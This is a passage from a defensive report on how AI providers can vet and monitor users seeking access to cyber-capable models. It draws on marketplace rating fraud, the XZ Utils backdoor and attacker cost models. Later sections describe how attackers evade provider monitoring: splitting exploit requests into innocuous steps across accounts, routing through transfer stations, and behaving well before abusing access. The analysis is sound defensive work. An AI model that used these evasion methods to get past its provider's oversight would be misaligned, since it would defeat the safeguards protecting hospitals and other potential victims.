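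A provider that accepted referrals from existing members would have to limit how many each member could write, because the threat of losing access deters a member from selling false referrals only if he can sell just a few. In an invented example, a tester can sell false referrals for $5,000 each. Each carries a 10% chance of exposure, and if he is exposed he loses access worth $60,000 to him. If he can write only two, he earns $10,000 but has a 19% chance of losing his access, an expected loss of $11,400, so selling them isn't quite worth it. If he can write twenty, he earns $100,000, which is more than he would lose even if he were certain to be caught.

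Seuken and Parkes describe credit networks, in which a member who vouches for someone has to pay whatever that person fails to repay. Members gain nothing by vouching for their own fake accounts, because they would have to cover the debts themselves. A provider can copy part of this by suspending the referee along with the impostor, but it can't make the referee cover every loss, since no testing firm could pay for the damage from a serious attack on a hospital. The firms with the most to lose would also probably stop giving references, even for people they trust.

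Judging referees on their referrals as well as their own conduct would also help. A plausible counterpart to the spies of model D is a real testing firm that does excellent work but also vouches for fronts. Nothing would look wrong in the firm's own use of the AI model, so the provider would have to notice that the people the firm recommends keep getting banned. That takes several bad referrals and records that connect them.

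Seuken and Parkes also propose a method that needs no such history. It takes any scoring method, recomputes each score with every possible group of up to K members removed, and keeps the lowest result. With K = 1, a reviewer would approve a firm only if its application still passed after any one of its references was removed. This stops an attacker with one accomplice, but not one with two. It also rejects an honest firm that has only one reference the provider can check, and a tester in her first year of business may have had only one client. Seuken and Parkes warn that when people meet at random, the chance of having K separate reports about someone falls exponentially as K rises.

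## Feedback fraud in online marketplaces

Most of the attacks on EigenTrust were simulated, and the researchers decided what the attackers would do. Online marketplaces have used reputation systems for more than two decades with real people who have money at stake. They usually ask buyers to rate a seller after each sale and show the ratings to later buyers. Well-rated sellers attract more customers and can often charge more, which gives sellers a reason to buy fake ratings.

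### One-cent sales on eBay

In the mid-2000s, eBay buyers and sellers rated each other after a sale, and a one-cent sale could add as much to a user's score as the sale of a car. Between June and December 2005, economists Jennifer Brown and John Morgan found 6,526 listings, posted by 526 sellers, that made sense only as a way to collect ratings, according to *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007), a University of California, Berkeley press release. About three-quarters of the listings led to a sale.

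More than 80% of the listings let anyone buy the item immediately for a penny. eBay charged the seller 30 cents in fees, so he lost 29 cents on each sale and gained a rating. The buyer paid a cent and gained a rating too. A seller could collect 100 positive ratings for $29. One seller lost $87.64 on such sales before he began offering land at opening bids of $2,200 or more.

If eBay had weighted ratings by price, the penny trade would have been worthless. But sellers can stage expensive sales as well.

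### Staged purchases on Taobao

On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, a seller earned one point for each completed sale with a good rating. Taobao's payment service held the money until the buyer confirmed delivery, so anyone who wanted a fake rating had to fake a whole sale. Xu, Liu and colleagues infiltrated five websites that arranged fake sales and, for two months in early 2014, recorded the sites' activity (*E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, 2015).

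A seller posted a task on one of these websites and deposited the price of the goods plus a commission. A worker, often a student or a freelancer, then bought the goods on Taobao while imitating an ordinary shopper. The seller entered a parcel tracking number, which the website also sold, and usually shipped nothing. A few days later the worker confirmed delivery and left a glowing review. The seller then received the payment for the goods, and the website reimbursed the worker and paid them most of the commission. Commissions averaged 28 to 38 cents and a tracking number cost 40 to 70 cents, so each reputation point cost the seller between about 70 cents and $1.10.

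Taobao seemed to watch new accounts and accounts that had not passed an ID check more closely, so the websites sold workers older accounts for 20 to 50 cents each. Over 90% of Taobao's buyer accounts had passed an ID check, so passing one did little to distinguish honest buyers from dishonest ones.

During the two months, 11,130 sellers posted 219,165 tasks. By accepting tasks and then backing out, Xu and colleagues identified 4,109 of the stores. They compared the clothing stores among them with randomly chosen clothing stores of similar age. These are the reputation points that each group gained in four weeks:

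| | Stores that bought fake sales | Random stores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median store | 22 to 30 | 0 |
| Store at the bottom of the top quarter | 50 to 82 | 5 to 8 |

The paper's claim that fake sales raised reputations about ten times faster is based on the second row. That claim needs some caution, because the median random store gained no reputation all month. Many of the comparison stores may have been barely active, and a busy honest store would have gained more.

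Taobao punished only 89 of the 4,109 stores (2.2%) by closing them or resetting their scores to zero. If the risk stayed at 2.2% every two months, Taobao would punish about one store in eight within a year. Many sellers evidently found this risk acceptable, since 57% of those on one of the websites had been active for more than 100 days.

One website also offered a faster service, in which a seller handed over control of his store and paid $96 for 251 points or $2,080 for 10,001. Xu and colleagues followed 12 customers, who all got their points within a day. Taobao reset two of the scores to zero within ten days. The other scores stayed flat for the next week or two, so the points don't seem to have attracted many real customers. But someone who needed the score only to pass an entry check would have had it within a day.

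### Paid reviews on Amazon

Amazon labels a review "verified purchase" if the reviewer bought the product on the site. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) examines how sellers get that label for fake reviews. In private Facebook groups, sellers promised a full refund to anyone who bought a product and gave it five stars. For about 15% of products, they added a payment averaging $6.24. In 2020, about 23 of these groups were active at a time, with about 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to several.

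Research assistants followed the groups from October 2019 to June 2020 and identified about 1,500 products. A shopper couldn't have picked them out by their poor ratings, because they averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw them soliciting reviews, compared with 4.2 for competing products. (Earlier campaigns may have helped.)

The cost of a review depends mostly on the product. If the product sells for P and costs M to make, a review with no extra payment costs the seller

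M + P(t + f + c),

where t is the sales tax rate, f is PayPal's fee and c is Amazon's commission. With the rates the researchers used, a review of a $25 product that costs $15 to make comes to about $19.40. Each real sale earns the seller $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, a review costs about $24.40, each sale earns only $3, and the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for sellers who spend less on making the product. A useful signal of quality should work the other way round and cost a bad seller more than a good one.

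After sellers began buying reviews, their products received about twice as many reviews per week, and the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. Sales rose too, but many sellers also cut prices and advertised more, which could explain the increase. To isolate the effect of the fake reviews, the researchers used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. Their comparison group was sellers who had bought reviews just before or during the purge and so got little benefit from them. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a shorter summary of the work, estimates that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

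Within eight weeks of the end of a campaign, the average weekly rating fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1, sales declined, and a larger share of reviewers gave one star. The share of one-star reviews rose especially sharply for young products. This is evidence against the suggestion by some economists that fake reviews might work like advertising, by helping good new products get noticed. If that were usually true, real customers should have kept rating the products highly.

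Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, so it could recognise many fakes. But the deletions took more than 100 days on average, while the median campaign lasted six days. The "verified purchase" label didn't help tell fake reviews from real ones, as 98% of the deleted reviews had it, compared with 96% of those that remained.

### AI-written reviews and enforcement

AI has made fake reviews almost free to write, and readers can't spot them. In experiments reported in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people told real reviews from machine-written ones with 50.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing, and language models did no better.

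Specialised detectors can do much better on familiar material. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, trained one that scored 99.98% on a measure combining missed fakes and false alarms, but its performance dropped on an outside test of Reddit posts, news and film reviews. The detection company Pangram puts the share of AI-written reviews on Amazon's front pages at 3% (*Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*). Not all of these are fake, since an honest customer might ask a chatbot to tidy up a review.

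Cheap AI-written text matters less where a reviewer must first buy the product. Most of the $19.40 in the earlier example goes toward the product, so the total would hardly change even if the text were free. AI should make a bigger difference on sites that accept reviews without proof of purchase.

Looking at who wrote the reviews seems to catch fake ones better than studying the text. People in the Facebook groups review many of the same products, and rewording a review doesn't hide that overlap. A researcher who collected data from such groups told Nautilus that the network of shared reviewers reveals the buyers of fake reviews "with high accuracy". UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* mentions a test aimed at reviewers that was 93% accurate. An AI provider uses the same idea when it links applications by payment card or photo.

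Regulators have moved more slowly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has banned fake reviews since October 2024, with penalties of over $53,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026). It sent its first coordinated warnings fourteen months later, in December 2025, to ten companies, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). By then, the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, according to DLA Piper (2025). Many sellers are also hard for an American regulator to reach. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio could trace the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China.

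### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub is the main site where programmers publish code and work on it together. Users can give a project a star, which is similar to a "like" on social media. Security researchers publish tools there, and an applicant for a cyber tier might well mention a popular one. Stars don't appear in Anthropic's published requirements, but an in-house red team can offer published work as evidence.

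*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of GitHub stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. Either an account starred a single project and then went quiet, or a group of at least 50 accounts starred the same set of projects, with many of each project's stars arriving within 30 days. The search found about 6 million suspected fake stars. After the researchers excluded projects that had gained little from these stars, 18,617 projects and 301,000 accounts remained. In July 2024, about one in six projects that gained 50 or more stars appeared to have run a fake star campaign.

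By January 2025, about 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample, which suggests that the search mostly found real abuse. Most of the deleted projects were probably malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. Earlier research reported that some programmers buy stars to improve their job prospects, but Hao He and colleagues didn't measure how common this is.

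Fake stars attracted some real ones for up to two months, but only about a fifth as strongly as real stars did. After that, projects that had gained more fake stars tended to attract fewer real ones. The statistical model can't prove that the fakes caused the decline, because an inexperienced developer, for example, might both buy stars and neglect the project.

A reviewer could learn more from activity that takes work to fake. Accounts in the campaigns rarely reported bugs or proposed changes to code. The team also found 738 published software packages linked to the flagged projects, and 70% had no other open-source package depending on them. So a reviewer should ask who uses the applicant's code and whether well-known projects, whose maintainers have their own reasons to examine the work, have accepted the applicant's changes. Like CVE credits, this evidence is probably getting weaker because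 an AI model can now write a plausible bug fix.

Suspicious GitHub stars aren't enough reason to reject an applicant, because fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal, and applicants can't control who stars their projects. Even if the search were 99% accurate about projects, it would wrongly flag about 180 of them. GitHub could investigate further by checking IP addresses, which an AI company reviewing an application can't see.

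### Why people still trade with strangers

Despite the fraud, online buyers mostly get what they paid for, and reputation seems to be part of the reason. Resnick and Zeckhauser's *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* examined a large set of eBay data from 1999. Users left feedback more than half the time, and almost all of it was positive. A user's record still predicted future performance, but the score eBay displayed was far from the best predictor available.

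Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) reports that of 44 million US sales on eBay in October 2011, 0.39% received negative feedback and 1% led to a formal dispute. The post treats this as a sign that the system was failing, since disputes were more than twice as common as negative ratings. That is a fair criticism of the ratings, but 99% of sales went through without a dispute, partly because of refund policies and criminal law.

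One reason for the missing complaints was fear of retaliation. As long as buyers and sellers rated each other, a seller could answer a bad rating with one of his own. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that buyers became more satisfied afterwards and that sellers didn't leave the site at a higher rate. They concluded that satisfaction rose mostly because existing sellers behaved better. But Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels warned in *Engineering Trust* (2012) that removing every chance to reciprocate might produce too many complaints instead of too few.

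A marketplace can also use information it doesn't show to anyone. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, built a hidden measure of seller quality that counted missing buyer feedback against the seller. In an experiment on eBay, they used it to display better sellers more prominently, and they argue that doing so benefits platforms. A seller can buy praise more easily than he can get all his dissatisfied customers to leave positive feedback.

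Other design choices have raised the price of fraud without stopping it. A feedback point on eBay cost 29 cents in 2005, while a convincing Amazon review of the $25 product cost $19.40, largely because the reviewer had to buy something. GitHub's Trending page seems to filter out most artificial popularity. The researchers found only 78 of the 18,617 flagged projects there, though they may have missed some because their archive of the page covered only five programming languages.

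### What carries over to AI access

Marketplaces can tolerate a fair amount of fraud because most losses are small and they can refund buyers. If one $25 order in a hundred goes wrong, full refunds cost an average of 25 cents per order, which a marketplace can cover with a slightly higher fee. Unrefunded losses may be larger. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) estimated from a shopping experiment that fake reviews cost consumers about 12 cents for every dollar they spent, although teaching them about fake reviews cut the harm by 44%. Even then, a shopper loses only the price of a bad product, whereas an approved user of an AI model could steal a hospital's patient records, which no refund can undo.

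Marketplaces also have time to correct mistakes, since a false rating that Amazon deletes after 100 days stops misleading later shoppers. An impostor who applies for a cyber tier needs his record to look good only until the provider approves him. Approval can take only days or weeks, so bought stars or reviews could easily last long enough. A provider could ignore any public reputation gained in the past six months, but this would disadvantage honest newcomers. It could instead check the same evidence again a few months after approval, but the impostor would have access until then.

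The spread of AI-written text affects applications more than it affects Amazon reviews, because a description of past work or a redacted test report is mostly words, and the applicant doesn't have to buy anything to produce it.

In other respects, AI providers are better placed than marketplaces. Taobao couldn't see inside a parcel, so it had to rely on a tracking number and confirmation from a buyer who might be part of the fraud. An AI provider processes every request itself and can usually keep a record. It doesn't need customers to rate each other, and it can judge their conduct without publishing a score they could game. The upper tiers also have few enough applicants that the provider can phone a former client of each one, which Amazon can't do for every reviewer.

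AI providers may also have stronger reasons than marketplaces to police fraud. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) modelled Amazon's market and found that fake reviews eventually harm the platform, but that it has limited incentives to police them. According to UCLA Anderson Review, products with fake reviews sold 27.2% more units, honest sellers' products sold 4.4% fewer, and quietly removing the fakes hurt Amazon's short-run revenue more than any other policy in the model. An AI provider also loses a paying customer when it bans someone, but one publicised attack by an approved user could cost it far more than a subscription.

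Still, the AI provider doesn't see what a user does with an exploit. In an honest sale on Taobao, a real customer could complain if the parcel was empty. The owner of a hacked server usually isn't the AI provider's customer and may not discover the break-in for months.

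## Good behaviour followed by exploitation

An AI provider that trusts customers because of their past conduct can be misled by someone who behaves well only to earn that trust. Someone who plans to ask for an exploit in spring can spend the winter asking for help with spreadsheets. Until they ask for the exploit, their record looks just like an honest customer's, and requiring a longer record doesn't help if they are willing to wait.

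Delayed exploitation of this kind is most attractive to people who can get away with whitewashing, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. Someone who can easily replace an identity has little reason to protect its reputation.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When members found her out, she moved to other groups with new stories. After a similar hoax, a group for parents of premature babies checked that people really were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

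Their model explains why this suspicion is hard to avoid. Many players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats a cooperative partner, the cheater gets 2 points and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, both get nothing. After each round, some players leave for good and new ones replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is using the name.

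If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round. A player who cheats then gains 1 point now but loses 2 in the next round, so cheating leaves him worse off. If players can change names freely, he can cheat and take a new name, and the others will cooperate with him as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

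A sturdier arrangement is "paying your dues", in which veterans cheat newcomers some of the time and newcomers put up with it. If 10% of players leave after each round, veterans in a large population with very few mistakes have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. At that rate, a veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 point, but if he is still in the game next round, he returns as a newcomer and does about 1.11 points worse than if he had stayed a veteran. He has a 90% chance of still being in the game, so his expected loss is about 1 point (0.9 × 1.11), which cancels the gain.

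The average player stays for ten rounds and loses about half a point out of a possible ten. The loss is modest, but it falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. New eBay sellers pay real dues of this kind when they have to accept lower prices. Anthropic's rule that a small testing firm must have been registered for a year works in a similar way, because honest new firms have to wait as long as impostors do.

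An entry fee could replace the dues, but money matters more to some people than to others. Suppose a dollar is worth one point to a poor player and a hundredth of a point to a wealthy one. The fee would have to be about $111 to stop the wealthy player from cheating and rejoining. The poor player would stay away, because he can expect at most 10 points from his whole time in the game.

Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that people can't replace, much like the personhood credentials described earlier. Each person gets one pseudonym for each "arena", such as a marketplace or a family of support groups, and a trusted intermediary signs the pseudonym without seeing it. A bad record then stays with that person, so others can risk trusting a newcomer from the start. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to let others use their identities, which looks optimistic after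 Idena, where people did so for a few dollars.

Permanent names also don't prevent a first betrayal. With 10% of players leaving each round, a remaining player can expect about nine more rounds, so he loses only 9 points even if he is excluded for life. He would therefore cheat if a single betrayal gained him 20 points. Friedman and Resnick set the gain from cheating at 1 point, which suits a trade in playing cards, but a criminal who wants one exploit may not care whether he can ever use the model again.

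### The attacker's break-even point

The comparison of V and C from the beginning can now be more precise. Let C be only the cost of getting in, such as fees and documents, and let W be the cost of waiting until the provider trusts him. The provider approves him with probability p. Once approved, he has a probability q of being stopped before he succeeds, in which case he suffers a penalty L. Success is worth V to him. The attack pays on average if

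p(1 − q)V > C + W + pqL.

The left side is the prize multiplied by his chance of getting it. On the right, he loses C and W whatever happens, and L only if the provider approves him and then stops him.

Suppose entry costs $500, waiting costs $1,200 (say, six months at $200), the provider approves half of such applicants, it stops 80% of those it approves, and there is no penalty. His chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, so the attack pays if the prize is worth more than $1,700 / 0.1 = $17,000. These figures are invented, but they show which changes matter most:

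| Change to the example | Prize at which the attack pays |
| --- | --- |
| None | $17,000 |
| He has to wait twice as long | $29,000 |
| The provider approves a quarter of such applicants, not half | $34,000 |
| The provider stops 90% of those it approves, not 80% | $34,000 |
| He expects to lose $10,000 if stopped | $57,000 |

Doubling the waiting period does less to deter an attacker than halving their chance of abusing access undetected, and only the longer wait also delays every honest newcomer.

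The condition leaves out the victims' losses. An attacker who expects a $15,000 ransom from a hospital would stay away, and one who expects $20,000 would go ahead, even if either attack would cost the hospital $5 million. A waiting period that makes crime unprofitable for most people can therefore still leave the public exposed to very large losses.

A waiting period works best against petty abuse. A reseller who makes $10 from each account can't afford to spend $200 aging it for even one month. An intelligence service can afford it, and the extra cost may be close to zero if it already employs the people who will do the waiting. W can even be negative for an attacker who runs a real testing firm as a front and profits from its clients. Accounts that only have to exist for six months are also cheap, because one person can leave fifty of them idle at once.

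The formula assumes a single attempt. An attacker who can reapply after rejection has an overall chance of success higher than p, though he uses more resources.

### Sellers and markets that cash in

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) found in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* that eBay sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average. Some may have stopped caring about a name they were about to abandon. Others may have fallen ill, posted parcels late and then given up, so the data can't show how many planned to leave.

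Misconduct also seems to get easier once a record is no longer clean. After a seller's first negative rating, his weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage, so sellers had less reason to avoid them. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and in an earlier version of the paper Cabral and Hortacsu point out that they might come back under a new identity.

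Criminal markets on the dark web provide clearer cases of deliberate betrayal. These sites often hold a buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive. In an exit scam, the operators close the site without warning and keep the money. Evolution, one of the two largest markets, did this in March 2015. Its administrators took more than €11 million in bitcoin according to Europol (2015), though another estimate is $34 million. Sellers also run exit scams on a smaller scale. *Flow My FE the Vendor Said* (Moeller, Munksgaard and Demant, 2017) reports that malicious sellers regularly cheat buyers.

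The good history of the darknet market Abacus didn't protect its customers. Abacus opened in 2021 and reportedly handled over 70% of bitcoin-based darknet sales before it, too, ended in an exit scam in July 2025, according to *Drug supply>>Dark Web*, a statistics page from the UN drugs office (UNODC). Its reputation made the scam more profitable because customers trusted it with more money.

Whether operators run off with the escrow depends on how long they expect to stay in business. Suppose a market handles $1 million a week, takes 4% commission and holds two weeks of payments in escrow. The escrow is worth $2 million, or fifty weeks of commission. Taking it is more profitable for an operator who expects the police within a year, but not for one who expects to trade for ten more years. UNODC found that darknet markets lasted 1 year and 4 months on average between 2010 and 2023, so the temptation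 is strong.

The same reasoning applies to honest users whose circumstances change. A testing firm with a full order book has good reason to protect its access to an AI model. If the firm is about to go bankrupt, it has much less reason to, even though its record may look better than ever.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

In the best-documented case of patient infiltration in software, a contributor to XZ Utils spent more than two years earning trust before abusing it. XZ Utils is a free set of file compression tools that Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. Part of it also ran inside the remote login program on several popular versions of Linux, so someone who controlled XZ Utils could potentially get into many servers.

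*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by Google software engineer Russ Cox, records that someone calling himself Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless change on 29 October 2021. He then sent more, which still look fine in hindsight. In spring 2022, two other names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer, Collin, to hand over to someone new. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Tan might get a bigger role. By 30 December 2022, fourteen months after his first change, Tan could add code directly.

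Kumar's and Ens's email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes. Securelist, the research site of the security firm Kaspersky, likewise treats all three names as invented identities used together to manipulate Collin. If so, the attacker combined delayed exploitation with a small Sybil attack, earning trust through contributions and using fake users to gain it sooner.

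Tan used his new position to weaken the project's defences. In March 2023, he changed the settings of Google's automated bug-hunting service so that its reports on XZ went to him. In July, he switched off part of that testing, possibly for an innocent reason. On 23 February 2024, he hid a backdoor, a secret way into affected machines, inside files that looked like ordinary test data. As co-maintainer, he didn't need anyone else's approval to add code, according to The Intercept (2024).

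Andres Freund, a developer who didn't work on XZ, discovered the backdoor on 28 March. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux. Freund found it through the software's behaviour, not through doubts about its maintainer, Tan, whose long record hadn't exposed him.

If the work took half the time of a programmer paid $100,000 a year, it cost about $117,000 over the 28 months before the backdoor. With the same 10% chance of success as before, the attack would be worthwhile if the prize exceeded about $1.2 million. A secret way into servers around the world could easily be worth that to a government or a large criminal group.

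We can't tell from one case how common such attacks are. Cox calls it the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software, but successful attacks would be the hardest to discover. An AI provider would also be harder to pressure than Collin was, since it can pay reviewers and ignore strangers who demand that it promote someone else.

### Scores that fall faster than they rise

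A lifetime average is a poor defence against a customer who behaves well and then abuses his access. After 1,000 good days, one terrible day barely moves his average. A provider could count only recent conduct, but then the customer could repair his reputation as quickly as he damaged it. *TrustGuard*, a 2005 paper on peer-to-peer networks by Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, tries to solve both problems by combining current conduct, past conduct and the change between them.

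Let R be the share of honest transactions in the current period and H a summary of earlier periods. With the weights they used in one of their tests, the score is

0.1R + 0.9H + g(R − H),

where g is 0.05 if conduct has improved and 0.2 if it has got worse. Someone with a perfect history who suddenly does nothing but cheat falls from 1 to 0.7 in one period. Someone with a terrible history who suddenly becomes perfect rises only from 0 to 0.15.

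The summary H can also give bad periods extra weight. A user who scored 1 in nine periods and 0.1 in the tenth has a plain average of 0.91. If each period instead has a weight of 1 divided by its score, the bad one counts ten times as much as each of the others, and H drops to 0.53.

Srivatsa and colleagues simulated a network of 1,024 members in which attackers switched between good and bad conduct every ten periods. They measured the burden on attackers as the average amount by which their conduct was better than their scores. When the scoring system's memory covered 5, 10 and 15 periods, the burdens were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02, so the burden was nearly five times as great with the longest memory as with the shortest. The other weights in the scoring formula also differed between the runs, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

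An attacker who knows how many past periods a reputation system counts can time his behaviour to match. If it counts only the last five, he can cheat for five periods, behave for five and start again with a clean record. Srivatsa and colleagues propose "fading memories", which keep recent periods in detail and merge older ones into progressively longer blocks. With this method, eight stored numbers can cover roughly the last 256 periods. An AI provider has plenty of storage and could keep a record of every confirmed violation, though its promises about deleting data may limit what else it can keep.

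This approach has two weaknesses that matter more for AI access than for file sharing. First, the perfect user who turned to cheating still had a score of 0.7 at the end of that period, which may be more than enough for a second exploit. The attackers in EigenTrust's models C and D exploited a similar tolerance. Second, the score reacts only to cheating that somebody has reported and confirmed, so it can't respond to a hacked server before the owner notices the break-in. Srivatsa and colleagues describe an attacker who misbehaves while the authority that settles disputes is offline. His score stays high until after he has done the damage, then collapses.

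### Small steps and limits on harm

A provider could raise access gradually, so that a newcomer never has much to gain from misusing it. In the earlier example, the attacker had a 10% chance of success and waiting cost $200 a month. Each extra month of waiting therefore lets the provider grant access worth about $2,000 more to a successful attacker without making the attack worthwhile. The limit on that value would be $7,000 after one month and $53,000 after two years.

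That may suit spending limits or free credit, which a provider can increase by any amount. Access to dangerous capabilities can only be granted in larger steps. If a working exploit against a hospital were worth $500,000 to a criminal, the provider would have to make him wait more than twenty years to deter him. No honest tester would accept that wait, so for the most dangerous capabilities the provider has to rely on a higher chance of catching criminals or a larger penalty.

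In Friedman and Resnick's model, honest users also lose out when newcomers must start with low-stakes dealings. This wastes more than charging newcomers dues, which at least pass some value to veterans. A defender who spends her first six months with a weaker AI model gets less done, and nobody else gains.

Limits based on possible harm avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on how long anyone has behaved well. *Governments Should Mandate Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms to Counter Deepfakes* (2025) proposes limits of this kind. Small accounts could stay pseudonymous, accounts with some influence would have to link privately to a legal identity, and independent fact-checkers would review posts from the largest. An account that grew to millions of followers would face checks on each post even if its record was spotless. A similar rule in the XZ case would have required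 a second person to approve every change, including those by maintainers, though one of Tan's invented colleagues might have become that second person.

An AI provider could similarly let a testing firm aim the model only at systems whose owners have confirmed the test. This would limit attacks on live systems but do less to prevent exploit development. The hospital's web server runs the same software as thousands of others, so an attacker can install a copy on his own computer, truthfully confirm that he owns the computer, and develop the exploit there. Giving him only finished patches would make this harder, but honest penetration testers need direct access to the model.

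### Penalties that outlast the account

In the break-even example, a penalty of $10,000 raised the threshold more than any other change. If the only penalty is a ban and the attacker can return under a new identity, L is little more than the price of a new account. When Freund exposed the XZ backdoor, the attacker lost two years of work and a false identity.

A deposit can make L real even if the provider knows little about the applicant. Friedman and Resnick mention it as an alternative to entry fees, with a central authority deciding who forfeits the money. They thought this would be a problem on the internet of 2001 because many people distrusted such authorities, but an AI provider already has that role. In the earlier example, a $5,000 deposit would raise the threshold from $17,000 to $37,000. Honest members would get their money back, but a student might not have $5,000 to deposit.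 Members would also need a way to appeal if the provider kept their deposit.

Knowing a user's legal identity allows much larger penalties. Synack's *Criminals robbing criminals* reports that, according to the US Justice Department, the administrators of Wall Street Market, another dark-web site, were arrested after taking about $11 million in an exit scam. A person can't escape a prison sentence by changing usernames. But the penalty has to fall on the person who decides to exploit the access. If he got in through a paid stand-in, the police will find the stand-in first, and a hacker who works for his own government may face no penalty.

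A ban also deters more if it applies in more places. Friedman and Resnick describe this as choosing how broad to make an arena. If Anthropic and OpenAI shared confirmed cases of abuse, an attacker caught abusing one would lose access to both. But an innocent customer banned by mistake would also lose access to both, and customers might object to one company knowing what they had done at the other.

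### What a record is still good for

A user's history is still useful, because most people who misbehave aren't as patient as Jia Tan. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) fitted a model of how buyers learn about sellers to data from eBay. After 25 transactions, buyers could tell a good seller from a bad one with over 95% accuracy, even though the ratings were biased. This result depends on sellers being consistently good or bad in a way that shows in their work, so it tells us much less about a seller who behaves well for 25 transactions because he knows buyers are tracking his record.

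Suppose 100 attackers open accounts. Eighty are impatient, and each has a 90% chance of committing an obvious violation in any six months. The other twenty know about the waiting period and commit no violations during it. On average, the provider would detect 72 attackers in the first six months and about seven more in the next six. Fewer than one impatient attacker would then remain, on average, along with all twenty patient ones.

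The delay can also expose a patient attacker through events he doesn't control. The real owner of a stolen payment card may dispute the charge, or a shell company may miss its annual filing. His planned attack may also stop working while he waits. In February 2024, a developer proposed a change to Linux that would have made the XZ backdoor useless, apparently without knowing that the backdoor existed. Cox cites speculation that this pushed the attacker to hurry.

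A provider gets most of these benefits in the first few months. In the example, extending the wait from one year to two would catch at most one more attacker, while every honest newcomer would have to wait another year.

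## Detecting abuse and withdrawing access

Some attackers will get past any entry check, so a provider also needs ways to catch them after approval. It can link related accounts, check whether users are doing what they said they would, investigate suspicious accounts, cut off access and warn other companies. These measures work much better against an attacker who wants millions of replies than against one who wants a single exploit.

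### Linking accounts

Providers link accounts by looking for features that unrelated customers rarely share. In its February 2026 report on the distillation campaigns, Anthropic listed payment methods, internet addresses, request metadata, the servers that traffic came through, and timing. The accounts it traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns, as if someone were spreading one workload across them. Moonshot's accounts were harder to link because it used several types, but their request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of requests with the company's public product plans.

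One match between two accounts is weak evidence that the same person runs both, because a large service has so many pairs to compare. With 100,000 accounts there are about 5 billion pairs. If a match occurs by chance in one unrelated pair in a million, it will wrongly link about 5,000 pairs. Requiring a second, independent match that occurs by chance in one pair in a thousand would cut that to about five. But matches often aren't independent. Colleagues share an office network, a company card and working hours, so they can look like one person on all three measures.

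### Why bulk extraction is easier to detect

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with clear reasoning. Any customer might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Weak evidence adds up when there is a lot of it. Suppose one account in 5,000 belongs to a distiller, and a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from a distiller as from anyone else. One such request changes the odds from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 2,500, which is no reason to act. Twenty of them, if each is independent evidence, multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, and the account almost certainly belongs to a distiller. (Real requests overlap, so it would take more than twenty.)

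A criminal who wants an exploit for a hospital's web server may ask for it only once, and an honest security tester could have used the same words.

He might also split the job into steps that each look like ordinary research. The attack may then be visible only when someone looks at the steps together, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same problem and adds that users can spread the steps across several accounts and products.

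A transfer station hides its customers from the provider, which makes it harder to connect the steps of an attack. If the steps arrive through different stations, the provider sees several unrelated accounts, each with one harmless-looking request among hundreds from other people. Qian reports that Clio, an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across conversations, exposed a network of accounts producing search engine spam. Because spam is repetitive by design, she expects such systems to detect much less of an attack deliberately split into steps.

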